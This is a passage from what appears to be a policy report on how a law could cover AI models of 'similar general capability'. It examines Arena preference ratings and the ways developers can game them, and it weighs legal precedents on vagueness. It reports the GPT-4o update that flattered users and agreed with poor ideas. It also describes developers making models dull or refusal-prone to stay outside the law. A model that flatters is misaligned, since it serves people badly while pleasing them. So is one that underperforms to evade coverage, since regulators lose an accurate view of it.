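| Lead in points | Predicted win rate | Votes needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|---|
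| 7 | 51% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 53% | 1,200 |
| 45 | 56% | 230 |
| 100 | 64% | 50 |

These figures are minimums and ignore ties. With 1,200 votes, a real lead of 20 points would pass the test only about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, a regulator would need about 2,400 votes.

A rating doesn't measure whether a model's answers are good in absolute terms. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyzes Arena's data, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both are bad" votes. It also notes that the data don't identify the voters and that one person may have voted many times. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the voters represent the public.

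### How far apart are the leaders?

The next table shows some Arena ratings for the week to 22 November 2026, from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Model | Rank | Rating | Leader's predicted win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,527 ± 10 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 ± 5 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1,503 ± 9 | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 1,488 ± 4 | 56% |
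| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29 | 1,482 ± 8 | 56% |

The top thirty entries are within 45 points of each other, so a voter comparing the first with the thirtieth would still choose the thirtieth about 44% of the time. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model rated 1,305, should beat the leader in 22% of votes. This is probably because many everyday questions are easy enough for all these models to answer well. Ordinary chat has become rather like a saturated benchmark, except that voters choose by taste when both answers are good.

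Voters prefer one model over another more strongly when the work is harder and they can see the results. On Arena's web development board, where voters judge working pages, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 141 points, which predicts a 69% win rate. In text chat, it leads by 21 points, which predicts a 53% win rate. The two boards test slightly different settings of Fable 5.2, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

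### Tuning a model for the vote

A developer can't know what voters will ask, but it can learn what kind of answer they like. In April 2025, LMArena, as the company running the leaderboard was then called, said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the board was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced this statement and Meta's launch announcement, which had advertised a rating of 1,417 for this "experimental chat version". The version that anyone could download ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

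In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled training data, a user asked the tuned version what time it was, and it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no answer. The two versions were closely related, so the gap between their rankings probably came more from differences in presentation than in knowledge or reasoning. A law that relied on ratings would at least have to require that the rated version be the one on sale.

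Meta had also tried many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on Arena in the period before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A developer could see how each variant scored and publish only the best. The researchers, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, tested the benefit by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

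LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so chance could explain the gap. The margins for the two different variants also overlap slightly. LMArena also rejected the researchers' simulation of the advantage from private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the size of this gain depends entirely on how much variation in scores the simulation assumes. Using real Arena data, LMArena found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappeared as new votes came in.

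LMArena seems to be right about luck. After 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a rating by about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants should score about 13 points too high, and later votes would correct this. But real variants differ in how much voters like them, and more votes won't remove that difference. LMArena thinks helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the version people like most, but it is a weakness in a coverage test, because a developer could search among equally capable versions for the one people like least.

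The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues said that only some developers knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit as many variants as LMArena had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main point, that letting companies hide their other scores encourages them to game the system. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten variants at once, it will mark the new model's rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

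Developers can also train on Arena users' questions, because new questions closely resemble those from the month before. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in one model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result is not evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. That objection goes too far, since Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and Arena's own ranking.

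People can also cast dishonest votes. Blind voting offers limited protection, because models have recognisable styles and an organised group may be able to guess which model wrote each answer. New models are the most exposed because they have fewer votes. Claude Fable 5.2 had 5,216 votes in late November. If it had been winning half of them, about 320 extra votes in its favour would have raised its rating by 20 points. The same change would have taken about 5,100 votes for Claude Opus 4.6, which had 84,188. Votes against a model can lower its rating just as easily, and a developer hoping to stay outside a law could have a reason to arrange them. A site can look for suspicious patterns, but a regulator would probably want to verify who the voters were, which an anonymous public website can't easily do.

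### Length, formatting and flattery

People tend to prefer longer answers with headings and lists, even when these add no substance. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Arena's organisers tried to separate the effect of style from that of substance by adding style to the Bradley–Terry calculation as if it were another competitor with its own strength. For length, they used the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens between answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore counts 17 times as much as the same gap between answers of 500 and 520.

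Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while those for headings, bold text and lists were between 0.019 and 0.031. If LMSYS scaled its measures in the usual way, so that one unit is a typical difference, then a typical difference in length was equivalent to about 43 rating points, almost the gap between first and thirtieth place today.

Correcting for style changed the 2024 rankings a good deal. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the correction can remove credit for real quality. A reasoning model that shows its steps may give answers that are both longer and more often right, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate the effect of length from that of correctness without an experiment that varies length at random.

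Other biases keep turning up. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Arena researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues later examined emotional tone. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases. It deserves credit for looking for biases and reporting them, but each correction changes the ratings and could therefore change a developer's legal status.

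Flattery is the most worrying way for a model to win users' approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that this had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI had released the update even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

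The users in those trials gave their honest opinion, and a model can please people in a short trial while serving them badly over weeks. Whether flattery wins blind votes is less clear. *Chatbot Arena analysis*, by the blogger ascl1u, found that style alone predicted Arena's winners somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.656 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but that a measure of flattery had no significant effect. This is weak evidence, because an automatic measure may miss subtler flattery. Someone comparing answers from two anonymous models may also be less open to flattery than someone in a long conversation about their own life.

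### Do votes track capability?

Over several years of progress, user preference and measured capability rank models similarly. Across 13 well-known models with both an Arena rank and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.9. The sample isn't random, but agreement this strong is unlikely to be an accident. But as with benchmarks, the wide range of models inflates the correlation, and a coverage test has to compare models of similar age.

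There the agreement is much weaker. The next table takes five models from 2025, and the correlation between its two columns is only 0.3.

| Model | Arena rank, 22 November 2026 | Order among the five on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 96 | 4th |
| GPT-5 | 113 | 1st |
| Grok 3 | 158 | 3rd |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 175 | 2nd |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 260 | 5th |

Five models are too few for a reliable figure, but GPT-4.5 ranks above GPT-5 on user preference even though Epoch's index puts GPT-5 far ahead. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and R1 gain most on hard problems, which are probably a small part of what people ask in everyday chat.

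Similarly, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index in early 2026, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena's voters now rank them in the reverse order, with Gemini 3 Pro 24th, Claude Opus 4.5 47th and GPT-5.2 108th. The index used a higher effort setting for GPT-5.2 than Arena did, which may explain part of the gap.

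No OpenAI model was in Arena's top 15 on 22 November either, although GPT-6 Astra, which joined the text leaderboard in September, was leading Epoch's index that month.

Tests of professional work also rank models differently than voters do. In the coding part of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which has 60 tasks that call for a senior engineer's judgement, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 52.2%. Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, which voters ranked second and fourth, each scored 16.1%. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reported that Argon also ranked only eleventh on Arena's own index for agents, while Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first.

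One explanation is that many voters can't recognise a better answer on a difficult subject. The evidence is mixed. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's founding paper, experts judged a sample of the comparisons that users had voted on and agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time. But those comparisons set GPT-4 Turbo against much weaker models, so the better answer was often easy to spot.

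Surge AI, by contrast, disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it checked. In one, the voter preferred an answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells the work of expert judges, so it has an interest in finding that amateurs are unreliable. The figure is also hard to believe as a general estimate, since choosing A or B by coin toss would produce disagreement with about half of all votes. If votes were that uninformative, Arena couldn't rank old and new models as sensibly as it does.

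Arena has tried to get better evidence from people who know the subject. Its help page, *How to see AI Rankings in Arena Leaderboards*, describes separate rankings for prompts from expert contributors and prompts linked to particular occupations. A chemist who asks a chemistry question is better placed to judge the answer than a random visitor, so these rankings should be more useful to a regulator than the overall one. They still can't cover the skills that worry legislators most, because a voter can't tell at a glance whether an attack on a computer system would work, and a public website shouldn't be used to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct.

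### Counting users

Voting requires no commitment, so a company might learn more from what people do than from how they vote. After the Llama 4 episode, Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview that Willison quoted that Meta would "index primarily on the products".

Arena has moved partly in this direction. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents that draws on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the finished file, try again or express disapproval. Attractive formatting is less likely to improve these signals, because users need the work to be usable. The signals also distinguish better between models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4% on the board's main measure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 19.1% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.9%. But the method is new, and within one fortnight in the autumn Arena changed how it calculated two of the signals, which moved many models on the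 leaderboard.

Market share is a poorer guide to capability, because people also choose by price, habit and what comes with their phone or office software. Arena puts the median cost of a task at 24 cents with Claude Fable 5.2 and about one cent with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scores only 21 points lower. A firm that sends most of its work to MiMo may well know that Fable is better but not need the extra capability. Market share is also hard to measure for open-weight models, because nobody can count the people who run downloaded copies on their own machines.

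User numbers matter for harms that grow with the number of people exposed. The GPT-4o update was serious because so many people used ChatGPT, and it would have been just as serious in a weaker model with the same audience. Catastrophic misuse doesn't require many users, because one person with a sufficiently capable model could be enough to cause it.

European law mixes capability with popularity. *Legal Considerations* notes that the AI Act's criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk include user numbers. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion. A widely used model of ordinary ability could therefore be considered for the same duties as a frontier model. That is defensible if "systemic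 risk" includes widespread everyday harm, but it makes the category a poor definition of the frontier.

Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, has drafted a federal statute that bases some duties on a developer's number of users and others on its spending. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would apply the first test to developers that have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and whose products minors might foreseeably use. These developers would have to publish a specification of how their models should behave, including how they limit minors' exposure to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The duty to publish a framework for catastrophic risk would instead apply to developers that spend $1 billion on AI research and development over three years.

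This division makes sense because each trigger is related to the harm it addresses. Ball's user count responds slowly because it averages the previous twelve months. A new service that attracted 60 million users at once would take five months to reach an average of 25 million, and would then have 120 days to publish. That nine-month delay may be tolerable for a document about a product's behaviour, but it would not be for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

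### Preference as a coverage test

A law could cover any model rated within 20 points of Arena's leader. On 22 November 2026, that would have included five entries: Muse Wonder, Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of Gemini 4. Opus 5.5 had the minimum qualifying score, 1,507, on Arena's page, but IT之家's figure for the same week was 1,506, which would have excluded it. The rule would not have covered Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. A 50-point margin would have included Fable, but also at least 30 other entries, some of them cheap models that legislators would not have intended to cover.

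The test would also come too late for duties that apply during training, because Arena lets developers try out unreleased models but publishes ratings only for models available to the public. If a company kept its best model for its own staff, that model would never get a public rating. A regulator could pay its own panel to compare unreleased models, but it would need the developer's cooperation, and with that it could run proper capability tests instead.

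A developer can easily lower its model's rating. On the 2024 estimate, making a model's answers shorter than its rivals' by a typical amount would lower its rating by about 43 points, enough to drop Gemini 4 Carbon from first place to about 26th without making it any less capable. Arena's correction would undo much of that, but a developer could also make the model dull, slow or quick to refuse. Customers would dislike such a model, but that deters the developer only if it has to sell the version that was rated. In 2025, Meta entered one version of a model on a leaderboard and released another.

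User preference is more useful as supporting evidence, and Mowshowitz's original suggestion is probably its best use. Suppose a company has trained a model with enough compute to be presumed covered, but argues that the result was disappointing. If the company earns most of its revenue from chat subscriptions and users still rank the model hundreds of places below the leaders, the claim is fairly credible, because the company had a strong incentive to please them. The same ranking would be weak evidence if the company sold coding agents or had few public users.

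A regulator can also compare votes with benchmark scores to decide which models to examine. Frontier scores may be inflated if voters rank the model far down, and a model that its developer reports as weak may be stronger than its official results if experts keep choosing it. Either mismatch would justify a closer test but not a decision without one, since GPT-5.2 led a major index and still ranks 108th with Arena's voters.

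## Could the word "similar" be enforced?

For decades, American courts have sent people to prison for selling drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones, although chemists disagree about what the phrase means. A clause covering AI models of "similar general capability" would therefore probably survive a court challenge. It is more doubtful that a developer could plan around the clause, because some of the duties begin before the model exists.

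### What counts as fair notice

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a penal law is void if it is too vague. People must be able to tell in advance what it forbids, and police, prosecutors and juries need a standard that stops them from making up the rule case by case.

Courts don't demand the same precision of every law. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes the framework the Supreme Court set out in *Hoffman Estates* (1982). Criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights get the strictest review. Civil laws, economic regulations and laws that punish only people who knew what they were doing can be less exact.

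A law like SB 1047 would mostly fall in the lenient group, since its main penalties were civil and it applied to companies that can afford lawyers. Some developers might argue that publishing a model's weights is speech, which could bring stricter review. The bill also required certain statements under penalty of perjury, which alarmed many programmers. But as Alexander pointed out, perjury means lying deliberately, so a developer who honestly misjudged whether its model was similar would not have committed it.

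### Drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones

The closest precedent is the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Underground chemists were slightly altering banned drugs to make new ones that weren't on the government's list. Congress responded by treating a drug as banned if its chemical structure was "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug and its effect on the nervous system was, or was claimed to be, substantially similar or greater. SB 1047's comparison clause had much the same purpose, which was to cover models that performed like those above the compute threshold but were trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

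One vagueness challenge to the Act succeeded in *United States v. Forbes* (1992). The defendants had sold AET, which a drug company had marketed in 1960 as an antidepressant. Prosecutors said its structure was substantially similar to that of two banned hallucinogens. One government chemist agreed because all three belong to the same chemical family, but another disagreed because they differ in a part of the molecule called the amine group. Scientists couldn't agree on how to judge similarity, and a prosecutor had earlier declined to charge one defendant over the same drug. Judge Babcock dismissed the case because a reasonable person could only have guessed whether AET was illegal.

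A developer could make a similar argument if the government's own measures gave conflicting results for its model, as Artificial Analysis's index and Arena's votes did for GPT-5.2. If a statute didn't say which kind of evidence counted, two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions about such a model.

*Forbes* is an exception. Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024), in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, told the Supreme Court that federal appeals courts had "uniformly rejected" vagueness challenges to the Act. They argued that juries often have to choose between experts, and that many criminal laws use the word "similar". The brief opposed an appeal by Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie, whose company sold a smokable product containing the compound XLR-11. The company had switched compounds each time the government banned the one it was using, which made it hard for the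 two men to claim that the law had surprised them.

Their lawyers, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), replied in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the expert witnesses on both sides had agreed there was no objective scientific standard for substantial similarity. The trial judge had told the jury to give the phrase its everyday meaning. The lawyers also complained that the government doesn't publish a list of the drugs it considers analogues. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) declined to hear the case that November, which left the convictions in place but didn't decide whether the argument was right.

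The Court had come closer to the question in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces. Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Virginia. The Court held that prosecutors must prove that a seller of an analogue knew the law controlled it, or knew the features that made it an analogue. It added that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness by narrowing the law and limiting prosecutors' discretion.

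An AI law could borrow this rule and fine only developers who knew that their model matched the reference, or knew the test results that showed it. That would protect a small company that had never run the tests, though it might also encourage companies not to run them. It would do less for a company that had clear test results but couldn't tell from the law whether they made its model "similar". As Prelogar and colleagues note, the Court said that if "substantially similar" had no definite meaning, requiring the defendant to know more wouldn't supply one.

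In *United States v. Makkar*, Neil Gorsuch (2015), then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, called the meaning of the phrase "an open question" and feared that courts would wade into an "analytical swamp", one drug at a time. He overturned the convictions of two Oklahoma shopkeepers who had offered to let police test their incense. The trial judge had let the jury infer that because the men knew the incense had a similar effect, they also knew it had a similar structure. That doesn't follow, since aspirin and Tylenol have similar effects but different structures. A regulator could make the same mistake by treating a model's popularity, or its score on one test, as proof of similar general capability.

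The slowness of this litigation may matter more for AI than the vagueness does, because even a two-year lawsuit over an AI model would outlast the model's time at the frontier. Galecki and Ritchie sold XLR-11 before July 2012, and the Supreme Court turned them away more than twelve years later. The government had added XLR-11 to its list in 2013, so the ruling came too late to guide other sellers.

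### How a generic drug proves that it matches

Drug regulation has a more exact test of similarity. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) compares a relative definition of frontier AI to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves generic drugs. The maker of a generic can rely on the original drug's approval if it shows that the body absorbs the two products in the same way. The statute itself is no more precise than SB 1047 was, since it requires only that there be no "significant difference" in the rate and extent of absorption.

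The method comes from the FDA, which compares generic drugs with the originals. Under its *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), healthy volunteers usually take both products in random order, and researchers compare the drug's peak concentration in their blood and the total amount that reaches the bloodstream over time. Under an older FDA document, *Guidance for Industry*, statisticians calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average to the original's, and the whole interval must lie within a band, usually 80% to 125%. The limits are reciprocals, so if the generic delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic.

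A generic that delivers 95% as much drug as the original, with an interval from 89% to 101%, passes. Another that delivers 90% fails if a small study gives an interval from 78% to 104%, even though 90% is inside the band. The company can try again with a larger study, but the FDA requires it to report results from every such study of the same formulation, including the failed one. This makes it hard to publish only the lucky results, as AI developers can.

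The FDA has used this band since 1992, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. It has lasted because people agree on what it measures. A concentration of zero means no drug in the blood, so "80% as much" has a definite meaning. Capability scores have no such zero. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) scores 162.5, so the older model would just meet an 80% limit. If Epoch had started its scale 100 points higher, the models would score 30 and 62.5, a ratio of 48%. A band for AI models would therefore have to be a difference in points, and an authority would first have to choose the index.

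As drafted, SB 1047's clause was much closer to the Analogue Act than to the generic-drug rule. It left "similar" undefined, it was aimed at people who might get around a list or a number, and the companies it covered would usually want to prove that their product was different. A generic manufacturer wants to prove that its product is the same, so it has an incentive to pay for a good study. The generic-drug rule is still the better model, provided that an agency chooses the reference and the tests and doesn't rely on the developer being eager to test.

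### Forecasting a model that doesn't exist

Even a perfect capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. *Legal Considerations* points out that this makes it hard to regulate development with a capability definition, though a law could still regulate what happens between training and release. SB 1047 dealt with the problem by using the performance that "could reasonably be expected" from the planned compute.

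A developer would first train a series of small models with the methods it planned to use. It would plot their error at predicting text against compute and extend the curve to the full run. This extrapolation works fairly well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The developer would then use older models to convert the predicted error into expected benchmark scores, add an allowance for gains from the later stages of training, and compare the total with the reference model's scores.

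Most of the doubt comes from the conversion. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a company planned a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the reference was a 10^26 FLOP model from a year earlier. Going by xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3, each doubling of compute adds about 2.4 points on Epoch's index. The forecast then depends on how much training methods improved in that year, and Ho's range for that improvement is a factor of 2 to 50.

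| Assumed improvement in one year | Equivalent compute with the older methods | Expected score against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.9 points below |
| 10 times | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 points below |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 points above |

With a margin of 5 points, the company would be outside the law on the first assumption and inside it on the other two. It knows its own methods better than any outsider does, so it could narrow the range by training small models with both the old and the new methods. But an improvement can raise performance more in a large run than in a small one, and later training can change the result cheaply. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning training improved R1 so much that even a careful forecast based on the first stage of training alone would have been wrong.

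"Reasonably" means a court would judge the forecast by what a competent developer could have known at the time. The natural evidence would be a dated record of the small runs and the calculation, which a law could require developers to keep. A developer that ignored its own results, or left out a training stage it had planned, would have a weak defence.

An honest forecast can still be wrong. If the model turns out weaker than expected, the developer has taken precautions it didn't need, and the law should let it leave the covered category, much as the European rebuttal procedure does. A model that turns out stronger is a harder case. SB 1047's clause might have missed it, as it might have missed DeepSeek-R1. A better clause would also cover any model that tests show to be similar, with duties starting from the date of the result. The bill's spring drafts had a similar rule, under which developers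 who had claimed its exemption by mistake but in good faith could avoid penalties by reporting the error within 30 days and stopping use of the model until they complied.

A model could be stolen before it is tested, so it seems sensible to require good security from the start of any training run near the threshold and leave the more expensive duties until after the tests.

### Who may decide what "similar" means?

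In the United States, an agency would normally have to choose the index, the reference and the margin. For a federal agency, that process is slow and open to challenge. A California agency applying a California law would follow the state's own procedures rather than the federal rules described here, but the constitutional ban on vague laws applies to both federal and state laws.

To change a binding definition, a federal agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, take and answer public comments, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 days. Van Arsdale and Frazier report agency estimates of six months to over four years for this process, with averages of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the FDA. White House review can add several months for important rules. At its recent pace, the top score on Epoch's index would rise about 21 points in 1.5 years, slightly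 more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

An agency can move faster by skipping some of these steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did this in October 2023, when it put an interim rule on exports of AI chips to China into effect without the usual 30-day wait. Another agency relied on the exception for decades to issue weekly limits on farm produce, because it couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute, which would be safer than relying on a court to accept the agency's claim of good cause.

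An agency that relied on somebody else's index would still have to keep its own rule up to date. A federal regulation that adopts an outside standard must name a particular version, and later versions don't count until the agency amends the rule. Congress has more freedom. Its definition of "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book that its publisher keeps revising, and for toy safety it told the regulator to adopt future revisions of an industry standard. Congress could do either with a set of AI benchmarks, though naming a private index would give its owner considerable power over which companies the law covered.

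Courts can also overturn the agency's choice, and the Supreme Court made that easier in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under the earlier *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Now they decide for themselves which reading is best and follow the agency only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. A federal law told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor" but didn't fully define the term. In 2010 the department decided that it meant motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. A court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's reading as reasonable. Today a court would probably choose the better of the two readings, and the department could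 lose.

"Similar" is at least as open to argument as "small". The paper's example is a hypothetical federal statute with the wording that California's Senate passed in May 2024, which still compared models with a 10^26 FLOP model from that year. Suppose an agency announced that, because methods had improved, 2 × 10^25 FLOP was now enough to meet the comparison. Unless the statute expressly directed the agency to set that figure, a developer could ask a court to throw it out. And if Congress had authorised the agency to update only the compute figure, the agency might be unable to switch to another measure when compute stopped being a good guide to capability.

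Clear drafting solves most of this problem. Federal pesticide law defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one, and a statute could give an agency similar authority over reference models and tests. In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would now play a commanding role in deciding how to constrain AI. *Legal Considerations* argues that she probably overstated the ruling's effect, because an agency can still define a term when Congress has explicitly told it to.

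However, when Congress delegates power to an agency, the nondelegation doctrine requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws under it only twice, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices applied the same test, which some observers had expected the Court to tighten, and upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. An instruction to cover models about as capable as a named reference, to prevent catastrophic misuse, should easily satisfy the test.

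The major questions doctrine is a greater danger. Courts won't read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political importance unless Congress clearly granted it. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for coverage. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to catch a new, cheaper kind of model. A sceptical court might decide that Congress never clearly approved that expansion. The practical answer is for Congress to include capability in the statute from the beginning, even if the agency won't need it for years.

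### When a precise number fails

The American export controls on supercomputers show how a precise rule can also fail, though these difficulties make a fixed number look attractive. The controls used a measure of speed called MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Anyone could calculate the figure from a machine's design, so the rule gave clear notice of which machines it covered.

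*Legal Considerations* explains that the government kept raising the limit to avoid harming the American computer industry. In January 2001 President Clinton announced an increase from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS for countries such as China and Russia, and a year later President Bush announced another, to 190,000. By then MTOPS was failing as a measure, partly because a buyer could link many smaller machines, each below the limit. In 2006 the government replaced it with a different measure.

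Officials could revise the MTOPS threshold and did so more often than the European Commission has revised its own threshold. The revisions kept the rule from covering too many computers but couldn't make MTOPS a good measure of what a buyer could do. An agency allowed to change only the compute figure in an AI law could have the same problem.

### Choosing between certainty and flexibility

A plain compute threshold is still the best choice for a law that Congress or a state legislature will revisit every two or three years. It is predictable and leaves little to litigate. Legislatures rarely keep to such a schedule, though, so the threshold becomes outdated.

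The opposite choice is to write "similar general capability" into the statute and let judges decide what it means. Alexander defended this approach to SB 1047 by saying that "this is how every law works", and the history of the Analogue Act largely supports him on whether such a law can survive a court challenge. That history is less encouraging about how well the law would work, because the first authoritative ruling might concern a model that nobody used any more. Agencies worried about losing in court might also avoid close cases.

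A statutory standard that a named agency must make concrete seems better than either. The statute would set the purpose and the comparison, and expressly let the agency choose and replace both the tests and the numbers. The agency would publish the reference models, the version of each test and the margin. A published list helps in chemical regulation, where manufacturers can check the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of known chemicals to see whether theirs count as "new". For models near the margin, the agency could give a binding answer before training, based on the developer's forecast. The FDA does something milder when it reviews an unusual study design before a generic manufacturer begins the study.

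The main objection is that this gives unelected officials a lot of influence over which companies the law covers, and that they may be slow or give in to lobbying. Court review and a duty to publish reasons would limit the first problem. To guard against the second, SB 1047's final version kept the original compute figures in force if the state agency failed to set new ones by 2027. A capability law could likewise fall back on 10^26 FLOP whenever the agency's tests were out of date, so delay would make coverage less accurate but wouldn't leave the law without a coverage test.
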